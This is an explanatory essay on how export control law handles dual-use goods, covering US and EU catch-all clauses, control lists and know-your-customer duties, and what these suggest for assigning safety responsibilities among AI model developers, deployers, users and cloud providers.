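# Assigning safety duties for general-purpose AI models: what dual-use export controls show

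## Dual-use goods, general-purpose models and the parties who handle them

Export control laws restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. Much of this law deals with dual-use items, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also serve an army or a weapons programme. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, now face a similar difficulty, because the same model can be used for harmless or dangerous work and people the developer never meets often decide which.

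Chemical manufacturing equipment is the classic physical example of a dual-use good. In June 1981, during its war with Iran, Iraq set up a chemical weapons project inside its Ministry of Defence. Two months later, a decree gave the project a civilian identity as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. *The Chemical Weapons Programme*, by the United Nations inspectors for Iraq (UNMOVIC), explains why pesticides made good cover. Pesticides and nerve agents can both be made in corrosion-resistant batch equipment, and they share many raw materials. Iraq also had a real need for farm chemicals, and no international rule at the time prevented the purchases. Foreign companies designed, equipped and built much of the complex, believing it was a commercial venture. One company, which the Iraqis had not told what its plant would make, pulled out, so Iraq had to finish the building itself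 and ended up with a plant poorly suited to the nerve agent it wanted.

The AI case, from 2026, concerns Anthropic's model Mythos. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the company had warned that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them. Anthropic initially gave a preview version to selected organisations, including more than 40 that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own systems and open-source code.

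In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, and a US government order placed both under export control that same month. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, lacks some of those safeguards. Both versions use the same underlying model, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

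Dual-use goods and general-purpose models both raise the question of who must prevent a harmful use that the maker did not choose. The maker knows the product well but knows little about the buyer. The buyer knows the purpose and has a strong reason to hide a harmful one. Dealers, builders and carriers come between the maker and the buyer, and each knows a little about the product and its purpose.

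### Terms and authorities

Much of the working vocabulary comes from the United States, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and grants or refuses licences under them. An "item" in the EAR can be a physical commodity, software or "technology", which means technical information. BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations, describes a dual-use item as one that has civil uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The EAR also cover purely civilian items, so BIS does not have to show that a product is partly military before the regulations can apply to it.

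The glossary of the Bureau of Industry and Security supplies most of the other terms:

- A licence is the bureau's authorisation for an export, a re-export or another regulated activity.
- An exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of an item out of the country.
- An end user is the person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it. A forwarding agent or other intermediary does not count, though the purchaser may.

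The glossary has no entry for "end use". UA Little Rock, a US university, defines it as a detailed description of how the final recipient intends to use the goods. Before shipping, an exporter can ask only about this declared intention, but the law is meant to control how the item is finally used. In Iraq, the declared and actual uses were very different.

Most exports need no licence application. An export can require a licence because the item is on the Commerce Control List and a licence is required for that item and destination, because the destination is under embargo, or because of the end user or end use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that policy debate tends to focus on listed items and blacklisted customers and to neglect the end-use rules known as catch-all clauses, which can require a licence for any item, listed or not.

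The EAR were originally based on the Export Administration Act of 1979, a temporary law. Whenever it lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency economic powers. Congress replaced this arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is the first legal authority listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 772—Definitions of Terms* (2019). The European Union has its own dual-use regulation, currently Regulation 2021/821, which replaced Regulation 428/2009. Its common list of dual-use items implements in EU law what governments have agreed in several international groups.

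One of those groups, the Australia Group, grew directly out of the Iraqi case. In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries introduced export controls, but these differed between countries, and buyers soon tried to get round them. The United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024) says that Australia then called a meeting of 15 countries and the European Commission, held in Brussels in June 1985. The group now has 42 member countries. It is an informal arrangement in which members agree on common lists and each applies them through its own law.

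The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is a good example of list-based control, which requires a licence for an item because of its technical properties, regardless of who wants it. It covers a reaction vessel if the vessel holds more than 100 litres and less than 20,000, and if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of one of eight kinds of material, including glass and titanium. Equipment specially designed for civil work such as food processing is exempt if its design makes it unsuitable for weapons agents.

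### The parties in the AI supply chain

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model. Several firms may be involved between training and a user's request, and one firm may fill several roles. Anthropic, for example, develops Claude models and also offers its own chatbot built on them.

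| Party | What it does | Nearest counterpart in trade |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Manufacturer |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) or alters it in some other way | Integrator, who builds a component into a larger machine |
| Deployer | Offers a product or service built on the model | Reseller |
| User | Puts the product to its final use | End user |
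| Cloud provider | Rents out the computers on which others train or run models | None close; perhaps a carrier or forwarding agent |

A developer's control over a model after release depends mainly on where the weights are. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse a user's request, pass it to a weaker model or close the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train away any refusals the developer built in. The developer cannot see this happen or recall the copies.

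This difference already weakens the comparison with a manufacturer. A manufacturer ships a reactor once and has little control over it afterwards. The developer of a hosted model keeps the model and runs it anew for each request, so it is more like a contract manufacturer who makes every batch to a stranger's order. The developer of an open-weight model is more like an engineer who publishes the drawings, because there is no consignee to ask about and no shipment to stop at the border.

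The comparison between a modifier and an integrator fails because the modifier's work cannot be cleanly separated from the developer's. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), which calls the modifier a "model adapter", illustrates this with the component-parts doctrine in product liability law. Under that doctrine, the supplier of a component is liable for harm done by the finished product only in limited cases: the component was itself defective, the integration made it defective, or the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. The rule assumes that a court can still tell the component from the rest of the product. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would have to reconstruct what each party changed and how each change contributed to the harm, which makes cases longer and more expensive.

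Unlike a reseller, which passes on the goods it bought, the deployer of a hosted model often has only access to the model. But the deployer designs the product, writes the model's standing instructions and decides who can sign up, so it may know the customers far better than the developer does.

Users fit the export vocabulary worst. The EAR defines an end user as someone abroad, whereas a person misusing a model may live in the same city as its developer. A licence application can also describe one recipient and one purpose, but a model's user can switch from homework to probing a company's network within minutes, and no declaration made at sign-up will capture that.

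Cloud providers have no real equivalent in the chemical trade. A forwarding agent's role ends once it has arranged an item's passage, whereas a cloud provider supplies computing power for as long as the model runs. The provider could withdraw that power, though it may know little about what the model is doing.

### Why generality makes a model a poor regulatory target

List-based control works tolerably well for chemical reactors because their technical properties narrow down their uses. Almost all the equipment in a chemical weapons plant also has legitimate industrial uses, so the United States Government handbook calls it "inherently dual-use". But corrosion-resistant surfaces and special safety features are expensive, and only some industries have the unusual problems that require them. A licensing officer can therefore ask whether the buyer belongs to one of those industries.

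Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models lack a common set of risks for regulators to address. Older, task-specific AI is trained to predict one thing, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Systems for credit scoring, hiring and tenant screening all support decisions about people, so they share risks, above all unfairness and opacity, that one law can sensibly address. A general-purpose model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. Each of these uses has its own risks: unsuitable content in stories, invented facts and leaked client secrets in legal documents, and security holes in code. The only features common to all the uses are technical ones, such as the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. Legislators rely on these features because they are easy to measure, and the resulting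 rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Such rules can cover too little or too much. A threshold based on computing power can miss a misinformation bot that needs very little of it and catch a climate model that needs a lot. It also invites evasion. Wang and colleagues give an example from farming, where EU law on genetically modified crops applied to one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to produce crops with the same commercial traits and possibly greater risks.

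Testing the model before release does not fully solve the problem either. California's bill S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that testing only the model leaves out the users, the product and the organisation around it, which all affect what harm follows.

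Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reaches a similar view from an export-control perspective. Existing control lists can cover a model as software if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item, or as technology if it is "required" for that item's controlled performance. A model trained on data that an arms maker collected and labelled for one weapon system may well meet such a test, because its design shows its purpose. Basic machine-learning algorithms mostly would not, because they have too many uses. Software in the public domain is generally exempt. Brockmann concludes that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

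Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate the difficulty. They share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards and customers. One goes to the public with its cyber capabilities blocked, and the other goes to selected defenders with some of the safeguards removed. A control-list entry that described the underlying model would treat the two alike. The list also could not exempt a harmless design, as the Australia Group does for food-processing equipment, because the same skills are useful to defenders and attackers.

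A model's properties can still be useful to regulators. Wang and colleagues accept technical criteria as a last resort, on three conditions: rules aimed at uses are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. A model that can break into critical software arguably meets at least the second condition, and Anthropic's warning about Mythos concerned what the model could do, regardless of the customer. The case against crude measures such as computing power is much stronger than the case against testing directly for a dangerous skill, although a skill test can only identify models that deserve scrutiny, not distinguish good customers from bad ones.

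Generality also affects liability, because the law usually limits liability to harm that a person could foresee, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan by telephone. They still do not excuse developers, because developers are few, powerful and able to control the systems they release. The argument from control is strong for hosted models, since Anthropic can divert a request in the middle of a session, while a telephone maker cannot cut off a call in which people plan a crime. It is much weaker for open-weight models, because the developer's control largely ends once someone else downloads the weights.

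## Catch-all clauses: controlling the use instead of the item

When a government can tell little about an item's purpose from its properties, it can use a catch-all clause to base the licence requirement on the item's end use instead. Even an ordinary pump then needs a licence once the exporter learns that it may serve a forbidden end use.

Governments generally use both lists and catch-all clauses. A list is easier to apply, because the exporter can check it without knowing much about the customer. But the list is public and its limits are exact, so a buyer can order items that fall just outside them. The Australia Group's entry for reaction vessels starts above 100 litres, and a weapons programme could buy several 95-litre vessels instead. A catch-all clause covers the smaller vessels too if the supplier knows what they are for. If neither the supplier nor the government suspects the intended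 use, the clause has no effect, but the list still requires a licence for a 200-litre vessel.

### A list entry for AI models

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added AI model weights to the Commerce Control List, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories were exempt if they stored the weights securely and outside arms-embargoed countries. BIS would presume that any other licence application should be refused, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial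 Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described the danger in terms of uses, such as chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, but the control itself was based on the number of operations used to train a model. Another law firm's analysis, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), quotes the bureau's reason, that computing power is "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The bureau was thus inferring general performance from computing power, and dangerous ability from general performance. Both inferences are loose, so the entry could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, a weakness that Wang and colleagues find in compute thresholds generally.

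Perkins Coie estimated that when the rule came out, its threshold was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models, so it affected no existing model. The rule also excluded open-weight models of any size and closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. These exclusions made sense because a licence requirement achieves little when a foreign buyer can download something equally capable. But they made the control depend on what other developers chose to publish, and each stronger open release would have narrowed its scope. A developer could also have published its weights to the whole world without the licence it needed to send them to one bank in Brazil.

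The rule also did little to control remote use. Its conditions for approved data-centre operators, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), did not prohibit them from offering access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. A foreign customer could therefore use a model without being allowed to receive its weights.

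When a firm trained an open-weight model further and kept the result closed, the entry covered the new weights if the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. In practice the percentage was the limit, because the entry only covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations in total, and a quarter of that is 2.5 × 10^25. A firm that started from an open model of 3 × 10^26 operations could add almost 10^26 of its own and stay outside the entry. Fine-tuning a model for one weapons task would normally take a tiny fraction of that.

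The rule was much stricter about closed models from abroad. It covered any such model above the threshold, including fine-tuned versions, if the developer had trained it on chips that were themselves under US control. As Gibson Dunn pointed out, few advanced closed models anywhere would have fallen outside it, but it was unclear whether foreign developers would learn that it applied to them or comply with it.

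Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The same day it issued a separate policy on chips used to train AI models, which relied on the catch-all controls, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The announcement did not repeal the rule, and a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The office also found that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule was itself a rule, which Congress should have received for review. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, concluded that companies still had to weigh the risk of breaking the unenforced rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*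 (2026) formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed ECCN 4E091 from the list.

### How catch-all clauses arose

Iraq's purchases in the 1980s showed that a buyer could build weapons plants with goods that no list covered. Governments lengthened their lists, but a buyer could still switch to an unlisted item, such as a cruder machine or a chemical from one step earlier in the process. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order on the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The following month he launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), and during 1991 the Commerce Department wrote its main idea into the EAR. An exporter would need a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knew that it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to carry them. According to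 CSET, these catch-all clauses were for items that were widely available but still useful to a weapons programme. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* still uses "EPCI controls" as another name for them.

In 1994, the European Union put a similar clause in its first common dual-use regulation. A new regulation in 2000 extended it to military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and the 2021 regulation added surveillance technology.

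The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, applies the same idea to the definition of a weapon. It defines every toxic chemical and every precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention's lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection, but they do not limit the definition. Chlorine, which waterworks use as a disinfectant, is on none of the schedules, but it is still a chemical weapon if an army holds it to gas a village.

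The words about types and quantities matter because an inspector cannot observe an intention. A laboratory that says it studies antidotes can justify a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes. Export catch-all clauses contain no such test, although an unusual quantity may well alert a supplier. They are also narrower, because the convention bans the weapon everywhere, including at home, while a catch-all clause only requires a supplier to ask permission before a transfer abroad.

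The quantity test is hard to apply to AI models. One copy of the weights is enough for any use, so having a copy is no evidence of intent. The nearest equivalent is the pattern of a customer's requests, which the provider of a hosted model can see but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot.

### The American clause and its elements

The core clauses are sections 744.2, 744.3 and 744.4 of the EAR, which cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological end uses. Each has four elements, and a supplier needs a licence only when all four are present.

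A catch-all clause can cover almost any item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* covers "an item subject to the EAR", in addition to whatever the control list already requires. Such items include nearly all goods, software and technology of US origin, wherever they are, and some foreign products. A significant exception is published software, to which the EAR generally do not apply.

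This clause applies only if the supplier knows about the end use at the time of export. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the end use is highly probable. A manufacturer that learns about the end use a month after delivery has not broken the clause by making the sale, but it would need a licence before it sent spare parts.

A catch-all clause applies only if the end use is forbidden. For missiles, forbidden uses include installation, maintenance and repair as well as design and production. The clause can apply even if the supplier contributes only indirectly.

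Finally, the destination matters, though not equally for each kind of weapon. For chemical and biological weapons it makes no difference where the buyer is. The missile clause is more complicated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology*, an archived guidance page, divides it into three cases:

- The item is for a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 km, for use in or by a country in Country Group D:4, which is the US list of countries that raise missile concerns.
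- The item is for any rocket or drone in a D:4 country, and the supplier does not know its characteristics or use.
- The item is for a rocket or drone that will deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, anywhere.

A supplier who knows that a buyer in a D:4 country builds rockets, but not how far they fly, needs a licence because the range is unknown, whereas a supplier's ignorance usually means that it does not need one.

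Controls on ordinary military uses are narrower. Section 744.21 restricts exports for military end uses and end users in a few named countries, including China and Russia. In 2024, the section was a true catch-all for Russia because it applied to every item under the EAR. For China, it covered only a supplementary list of items, so it fell between a catch-all and a list.

### Support by US persons

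Sections 744.2 to 744.4 apply only to items that US law can reach, whereas section 744.6 restricts what "U.S. persons" may do. It prohibits them from supporting the same weapons programmes without a licence. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. According to PocketLaw's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, an unofficial copy of the section, support includes shipping a foreign item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, and helping with someone else's shipment. CSET adds that it extends to contracts and services that may assist the forbidden use in any way.

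This closes the gap that published software leaves. A US engineer who installs a freely downloadable foreign model in a foreign bioweapons laboratory exports nothing under US control, but still needs a licence for the work, which BIS would be unlikely to grant. CSET also argues that the section avoids the free-speech problem of prior restraint because it controls activities, not information. That seems right for an engineer working under contract, but it is less clear for someone who helps by answering technical questions, because that activity consists of giving information.

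BIS can notify US persons that a type of activity could involve a forbidden use. It used this power in October 2022 to restrict their support for advanced chip production in China. The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) states explicitly that a lack of notice does not excuse anyone who knows of a forbidden use.

In a 2021 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the section to military intelligence services in certain countries. In December 2022, Congress authorised wider controls on support for foreign military, security or intelligence services. The bureau's July 2024 proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would have used some of that authority to cover work for specified military and intelligence users and for military production.

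The November 2026 rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also added an end-use control on AI chips, section 744.24. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is about 760 high-end chips by the conversion that Perkins Coie used in 2025. If a data centre takes on such customers later, whoever then holds the chips needs a licence, even if they had no role in the original sale.

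Section 744.24 is partly a catch-all, because it applies only to listed chips and relies on an amount of computing power. The location of a customer's headquarters also matters more than what the customer is doing. Purpose is relevant mainly because of an exemption for the recommender systems that shops and social media companies run. Still, the change-of-use provision follows the item after delivery and imposes a duty on the party who can see that its use has changed, which ECCN 4E091 could not do.

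### The European version

In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 makes an exporter's duty depend on what the exporter knows. Article 4 covers unlisted dual-use items for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and for missiles that can deliver them. It also covers military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported illegally from the EU.

If the national authority informs the exporter that an item is or may be intended for one of these uses, the exporter needs an authorisation. An exporter who is aware of such a use but has not been notified must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. If the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use, the regulation imposes no duty but allows each member state to create one.

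| What the supplier has | United States, sections 744.2 to 744.4 | European Union, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Official notice | Must obtain a licence | Must obtain an authorisation |
| Knowledge of the end use | Must obtain a licence without waiting for notice | Must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation |
| Suspicion | Must resolve warning signs before going ahead; a high probability already counts as knowledge | No duty across the EU, though a member state may impose one |

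In both systems the supplier makes the first judgement, because only the supplier has seen the order. A US supplier must also decide whether the clause applies, and it breaks the law if it gets this wrong and ships. A European exporter who is aware of a forbidden use can leave that decision to an official. The European method seems fairer to a small firm without export lawyers, but it only works if the authority answers quickly and knows enough about the technology.

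Article 5 applies the same structure to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter is expected to learn of such uses through its own due diligence. Article 5 addresses a broader range of harms than Article 4 but covers a narrower range of items, because a cyber-surveillance item must be specially designed for covert surveillance. A general-purpose model that a police force uses to sort intercepted messages would probably not qualify.

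Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items on its own, for reasons of public security or human rights, and several states have published national lists under it. Article 10 allows the other states to use these lists. If Spain lists a product, for example, the Dutch authority can inform a Dutch exporter that the product may be meant for a use of concern, and the exporter then needs a Dutch authorisation. Without that notice, the Spanish listing does not bind the Dutch exporter.

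### A lathe and a fine-tuning service

A hypothetical firm in Ohio makes a small lathe that is not precise enough to be on the control list. A missile laboratory in a D:4 country orders one. The lathe doesn't need a licence under the list, but it is still subject to the EAR because it is of US origin. The order mentions rocket nozzles, so the firm knows the end use. The firm needs a licence if the laboratory's rockets can fly 300 km or more, or if the firm cannot find out how far they fly. It applies to BIS, which decides whether to grant the licence.

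Now suppose that the laboratory buys through a trading company, which says it makes parts for farm pumps. Nothing about the order looks odd, so the firm has no knowledge in the legal sense and may ship. Only the government can prevent the sale, by informing the firm that it needs a licence, and it can do this only if its own intelligence has connected the trading company to the laboratory. If the lathe had been on the control list, an official would at least have seen the order.

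The laboratory next sends wind-tunnel data to a US company that fine-tunes AI models and asks for a model that predicts the heating of a missile's nose. If the company sends back the modified weights, they are unlisted software or technology, and the analysis is the same as for the lathe. If it keeps the model on its own servers and only answers queries, it is legally unclear whether it has exported anything. That question is less pressing because the company is a US person that has knowingly performed a service for a missile programme. This is enough for section 744.6 to apply, even if the company started from an open-weight model published by a Chinese developer.

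The service would be harder to control under EU law. Article 8 of the regulation deals separately with technical assistance, but it covers only assistance with listed items. A member state may extend it to unlisted ones.

Most fine-tuning involves less personal contact than this. A customer can upload a file to an automated service, choose some settings and pay by card. No employee reads the data, so the trading company's deception would be unnecessary. The same laboratory could also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its own computers. Neither clause would then bind anyone except a US person who helps, because there would be no service or supplier.

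### Whether the existing clauses already cover AI

CSET argued in 2023 that the United States already had much of the legal authority it needed to keep AI models out of weapons programmes. It reasoned that the catch-all clauses cover any software or technology, including AI models, so a supplier who knows of a weapons use already needs a licence. If the supplier does not know, BIS can give notice. For example, a foreign company might plan to pass a US-origin model to another organisation abroad. If BIS saw a risk that the model would help develop a missile, it could tell the company that the transfer needed a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The controls on US persons would deal with open-source models. CSET thought the wider authority from December 2022 would be especially useful if officials could not define a clear technical threshold for dangerous AI systems.

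As a reading of the law this is persuasive. Its practical value depends on how often anyone will know. CSET itself listed three kinds of activity that the controls do not or could not reach:

- developing or producing AI when the people involved neither know nor have official notice that it could support such weapons
- activities of foreign persons abroad with foreign items outside US jurisdiction
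- activities entirely within the United States that involve no foreign person

These are large gaps for AI. A hosted model may answer millions of requests a day, and its provider has specific knowledge about very few of the people who send them. Capable open-weight models come from several countries. An export law does not cover a US citizen who asks a US model for help attacking a US hospital's network. The catch-alls were written for foreign state programmes with an identifiable buyer, and they fit anonymous individuals much less well.

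Brockmann, in a 2026 assessment for SIPRI, agrees that catch-all controls can apply to unlisted models, training data and algorithms. But the uses he says are covered at the international level are narrower: weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, and military end uses where the destination is under a United Nations arms embargo. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons give states clear guidance on when to refuse a licence, but states have no such agreement on most other military and security uses of AI. They are still debating how much autonomy to accept in weapons and in the choice of targets, so even an exporter that knows exactly how a foreign army will use a model may not know whether its own government objects.

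### Vagueness and uneven enforcement

A supplier can measure a vessel, but it has to guess how a court or an official would interpret phrases such as "may be intended" or "indirectly". This is harder with a general-purpose model, which can help a weapons programme even with translation and payroll. If the clause covers every kind of help, it forbids almost all business with certain customers. If it covers only direct help, a patient buyer can avoid it by splitting its work into harmless pieces.

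Official notice removes the exporter's doubt about a single transaction, and the European duty to notify passes the question to the authority. Brockmann suggests that states also publish which end uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including integration into fully autonomous weapons. This would help honest suppliers without giving evasive buyers a technical limit to design around. Some vagueness has to remain, though, because an attempt to list every forbidden use would leave gaps, as lists of controlled items do.

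Technical thresholds are also less exact than they look. To apply ECCN 4E091, a developer near the threshold would have had to judge whether its closed model performed as well as the best open-weight one, and there is no agreed measure for that comparison.

Uneven enforcement is the more serious problem. Customs officers can open a crate, but software and model weights usually cross borders electronically, where the authorities see very little. Brockmann notes that enforcement therefore depends on special audits and digital forensics, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. States also differ in how strictly they interpret the same terms. Within the EU, an exporter with grounds for suspicion may have a duty in one member state but not in another.

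Lists have some of these problems too. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it, and catching someone who copied weights across a border would have been just as hard. For a listed item, though, an investigator may only need to show what the item was and where it went. Under a catch-all clause, the investigator must also show what the supplier knew, and the best evidence of that is in the supplier's own files. A company that questions its customers creates such evidence and takes on duties as a result. Unless the law also penalises a failure to ask, a careless competitor creates less evidence and may keep the sale.

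## What a supplier must know and must ask

US export rules penalise some failures to ask, because they define knowledge to include more than what a supplier has confirmed. The EAR's definition, which BIS (2024) reproduces in guidance to industry, covers both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". An investigator can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

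The high-probability test has been in the EAR since 1996. In *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, Carlson and Huneke note that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, has used the same definition since 1988. They say the test targets wilful blindness, and they expect BIS to prove this from circumstantial evidence, as bribery prosecutors do. In one bribery case, the defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that privatisations there were especially risky. He also knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly, and he put shell companies between himself and the partner. Together, these facts showed he was aware of a high probability of bribery.

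The EAR don't specify what percentage counts as a "high" probability. They also treat "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of one term, although a careless person can have reason to know something without realising it. The Treasury Department's definition of knowledge for its rules on investment abroad, *31 CFR 850.216* (2024), lists reason to know separately from awareness of a high probability. The EAR's wording therefore leaves some doubt about whether a supplier that honestly overlooked an obvious warning counts as having knowledge.

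### One sale with changing facts

Suppose a company in Minnesota receives an order for a freeze-dryer from a foreign dairy, which says it will use the machine to preserve yoghurt cultures. The same machine could preserve bacteria for a weapon. This freeze-dryer is too small to be on the control list, so the sale could need a licence only under the catch-all clause for chemical and biological weapons.

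| State of mind | Facts of the sale | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The dairy's engineer writes that an army laboratory will use the machine to preserve anthrax for weapons | Obtain a licence or refuse the order |
| Reason to know | The delivery address belongs to a military germ-weapons institute, the dairy seems to have no plant, and the sales manager tells staff not to ask about it | The same, because awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge |
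| Suspicion | The dairy is genuine but declines installation and training that are included in the price | Inquire before shipping |
| Innocent ignorance | The dairy is genuine and its order looks normal, but it secretly plans to pass the machine to the laboratory | Nothing more; the company may ship |

The company has to resolve its suspicion before shipping. The dairy may explain that it already owns two of these machines and has engineers who can install a third. If the company's service records confirm this, the company can ship. If the dairy will not explain and then asks for delivery to a freight forwarder, the company has more reason for concern. If it ships anyway, BIS may find that it had knowledge.

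Innocent ignorance protects a supplier only under rules that require knowledge. Many exports to parties on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, need a licence even if the exporter has not noticed the listing. Ignorance of the law is no protection either. In January 2026, BIS announced a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte, a German company, over 13 transfers of goods, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, inside China to a chipmaker on the list. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026), third parties made the transfers, and BIS penalised Exyte for "causing" them. An enforcement update on the legal news site Mondaq reports that Exyte's Chinese unit knew who the end user was, but BIS accepted that the unit did not understand that a licence was necessary.

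### The know-your-customer guidance

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells exporters how to act under the knowledge standard. The first step is to look for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an item may go to an inappropriate use, user or destination. For example, a small bakery might order several sophisticated lasers, or a customer might want 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. A buyer might also offer cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, or want a product despite knowing little about it.

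If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire about the end use, the end user or the final destination. Otherwise, it generally has no duty to verify what the customer says, and may repeat the customer's statements in its own export documents. This limit favours a buyer with a good cover story. Iraq's supposed pesticide enterprise, for example, could have given ordinary answers to a supplier's questions.

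The guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. A company would be doing this if, for instance, it had its sales staff ask customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so staff need to pass red flags to a senior person who can assess them.

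After the inquiry, the exporter reassesses everything it has learned and can ship if it has explained or justified the red flags. Otherwise, it should decline the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, usually in a licence application. An exporter that turns the customer away has followed the guidance, but the customer may then take a more convincing story to a competitor.

### The attempt to rewrite the standard

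In October 2004, BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* proposed a more objective test of knowledge. A supplier would have knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was "more likely than not". BIS said that this did not change its policy, because companies already treated such facts as highly probable. But a supplier that puts the chance of a weapons use at 55% would clearly have knowledge under the proposed wording, but might not under the existing wording. The reasonable-person test would also have covered a supplier that overlooked an obvious warning.

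Under the proposal, the duty depended on the supplier's position. A manufacturer selling custom equipment in an industry it knew well would have to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of standard products. The same fact could be a red flag for one party and not for another. For example, a freight forwarder might see that a stopover made no sense for the stated destination when the exporter could not. BIS also wanted to expand its list of red flags from 12 to 23 and to treat deliberate avoidance of information as evidence of knowledge.

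BIS offered suppliers a safe harbour from penalties that depend on imputed knowledge. To qualify, a supplier would have to meet the other licence requirements, check the parties against government lists, resolve the red flags and report to BIS how it had done so. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. Even if BIS accepted the report, a supplier would not be protected if it actually knew of a forbidden use or had withheld relevant facts.

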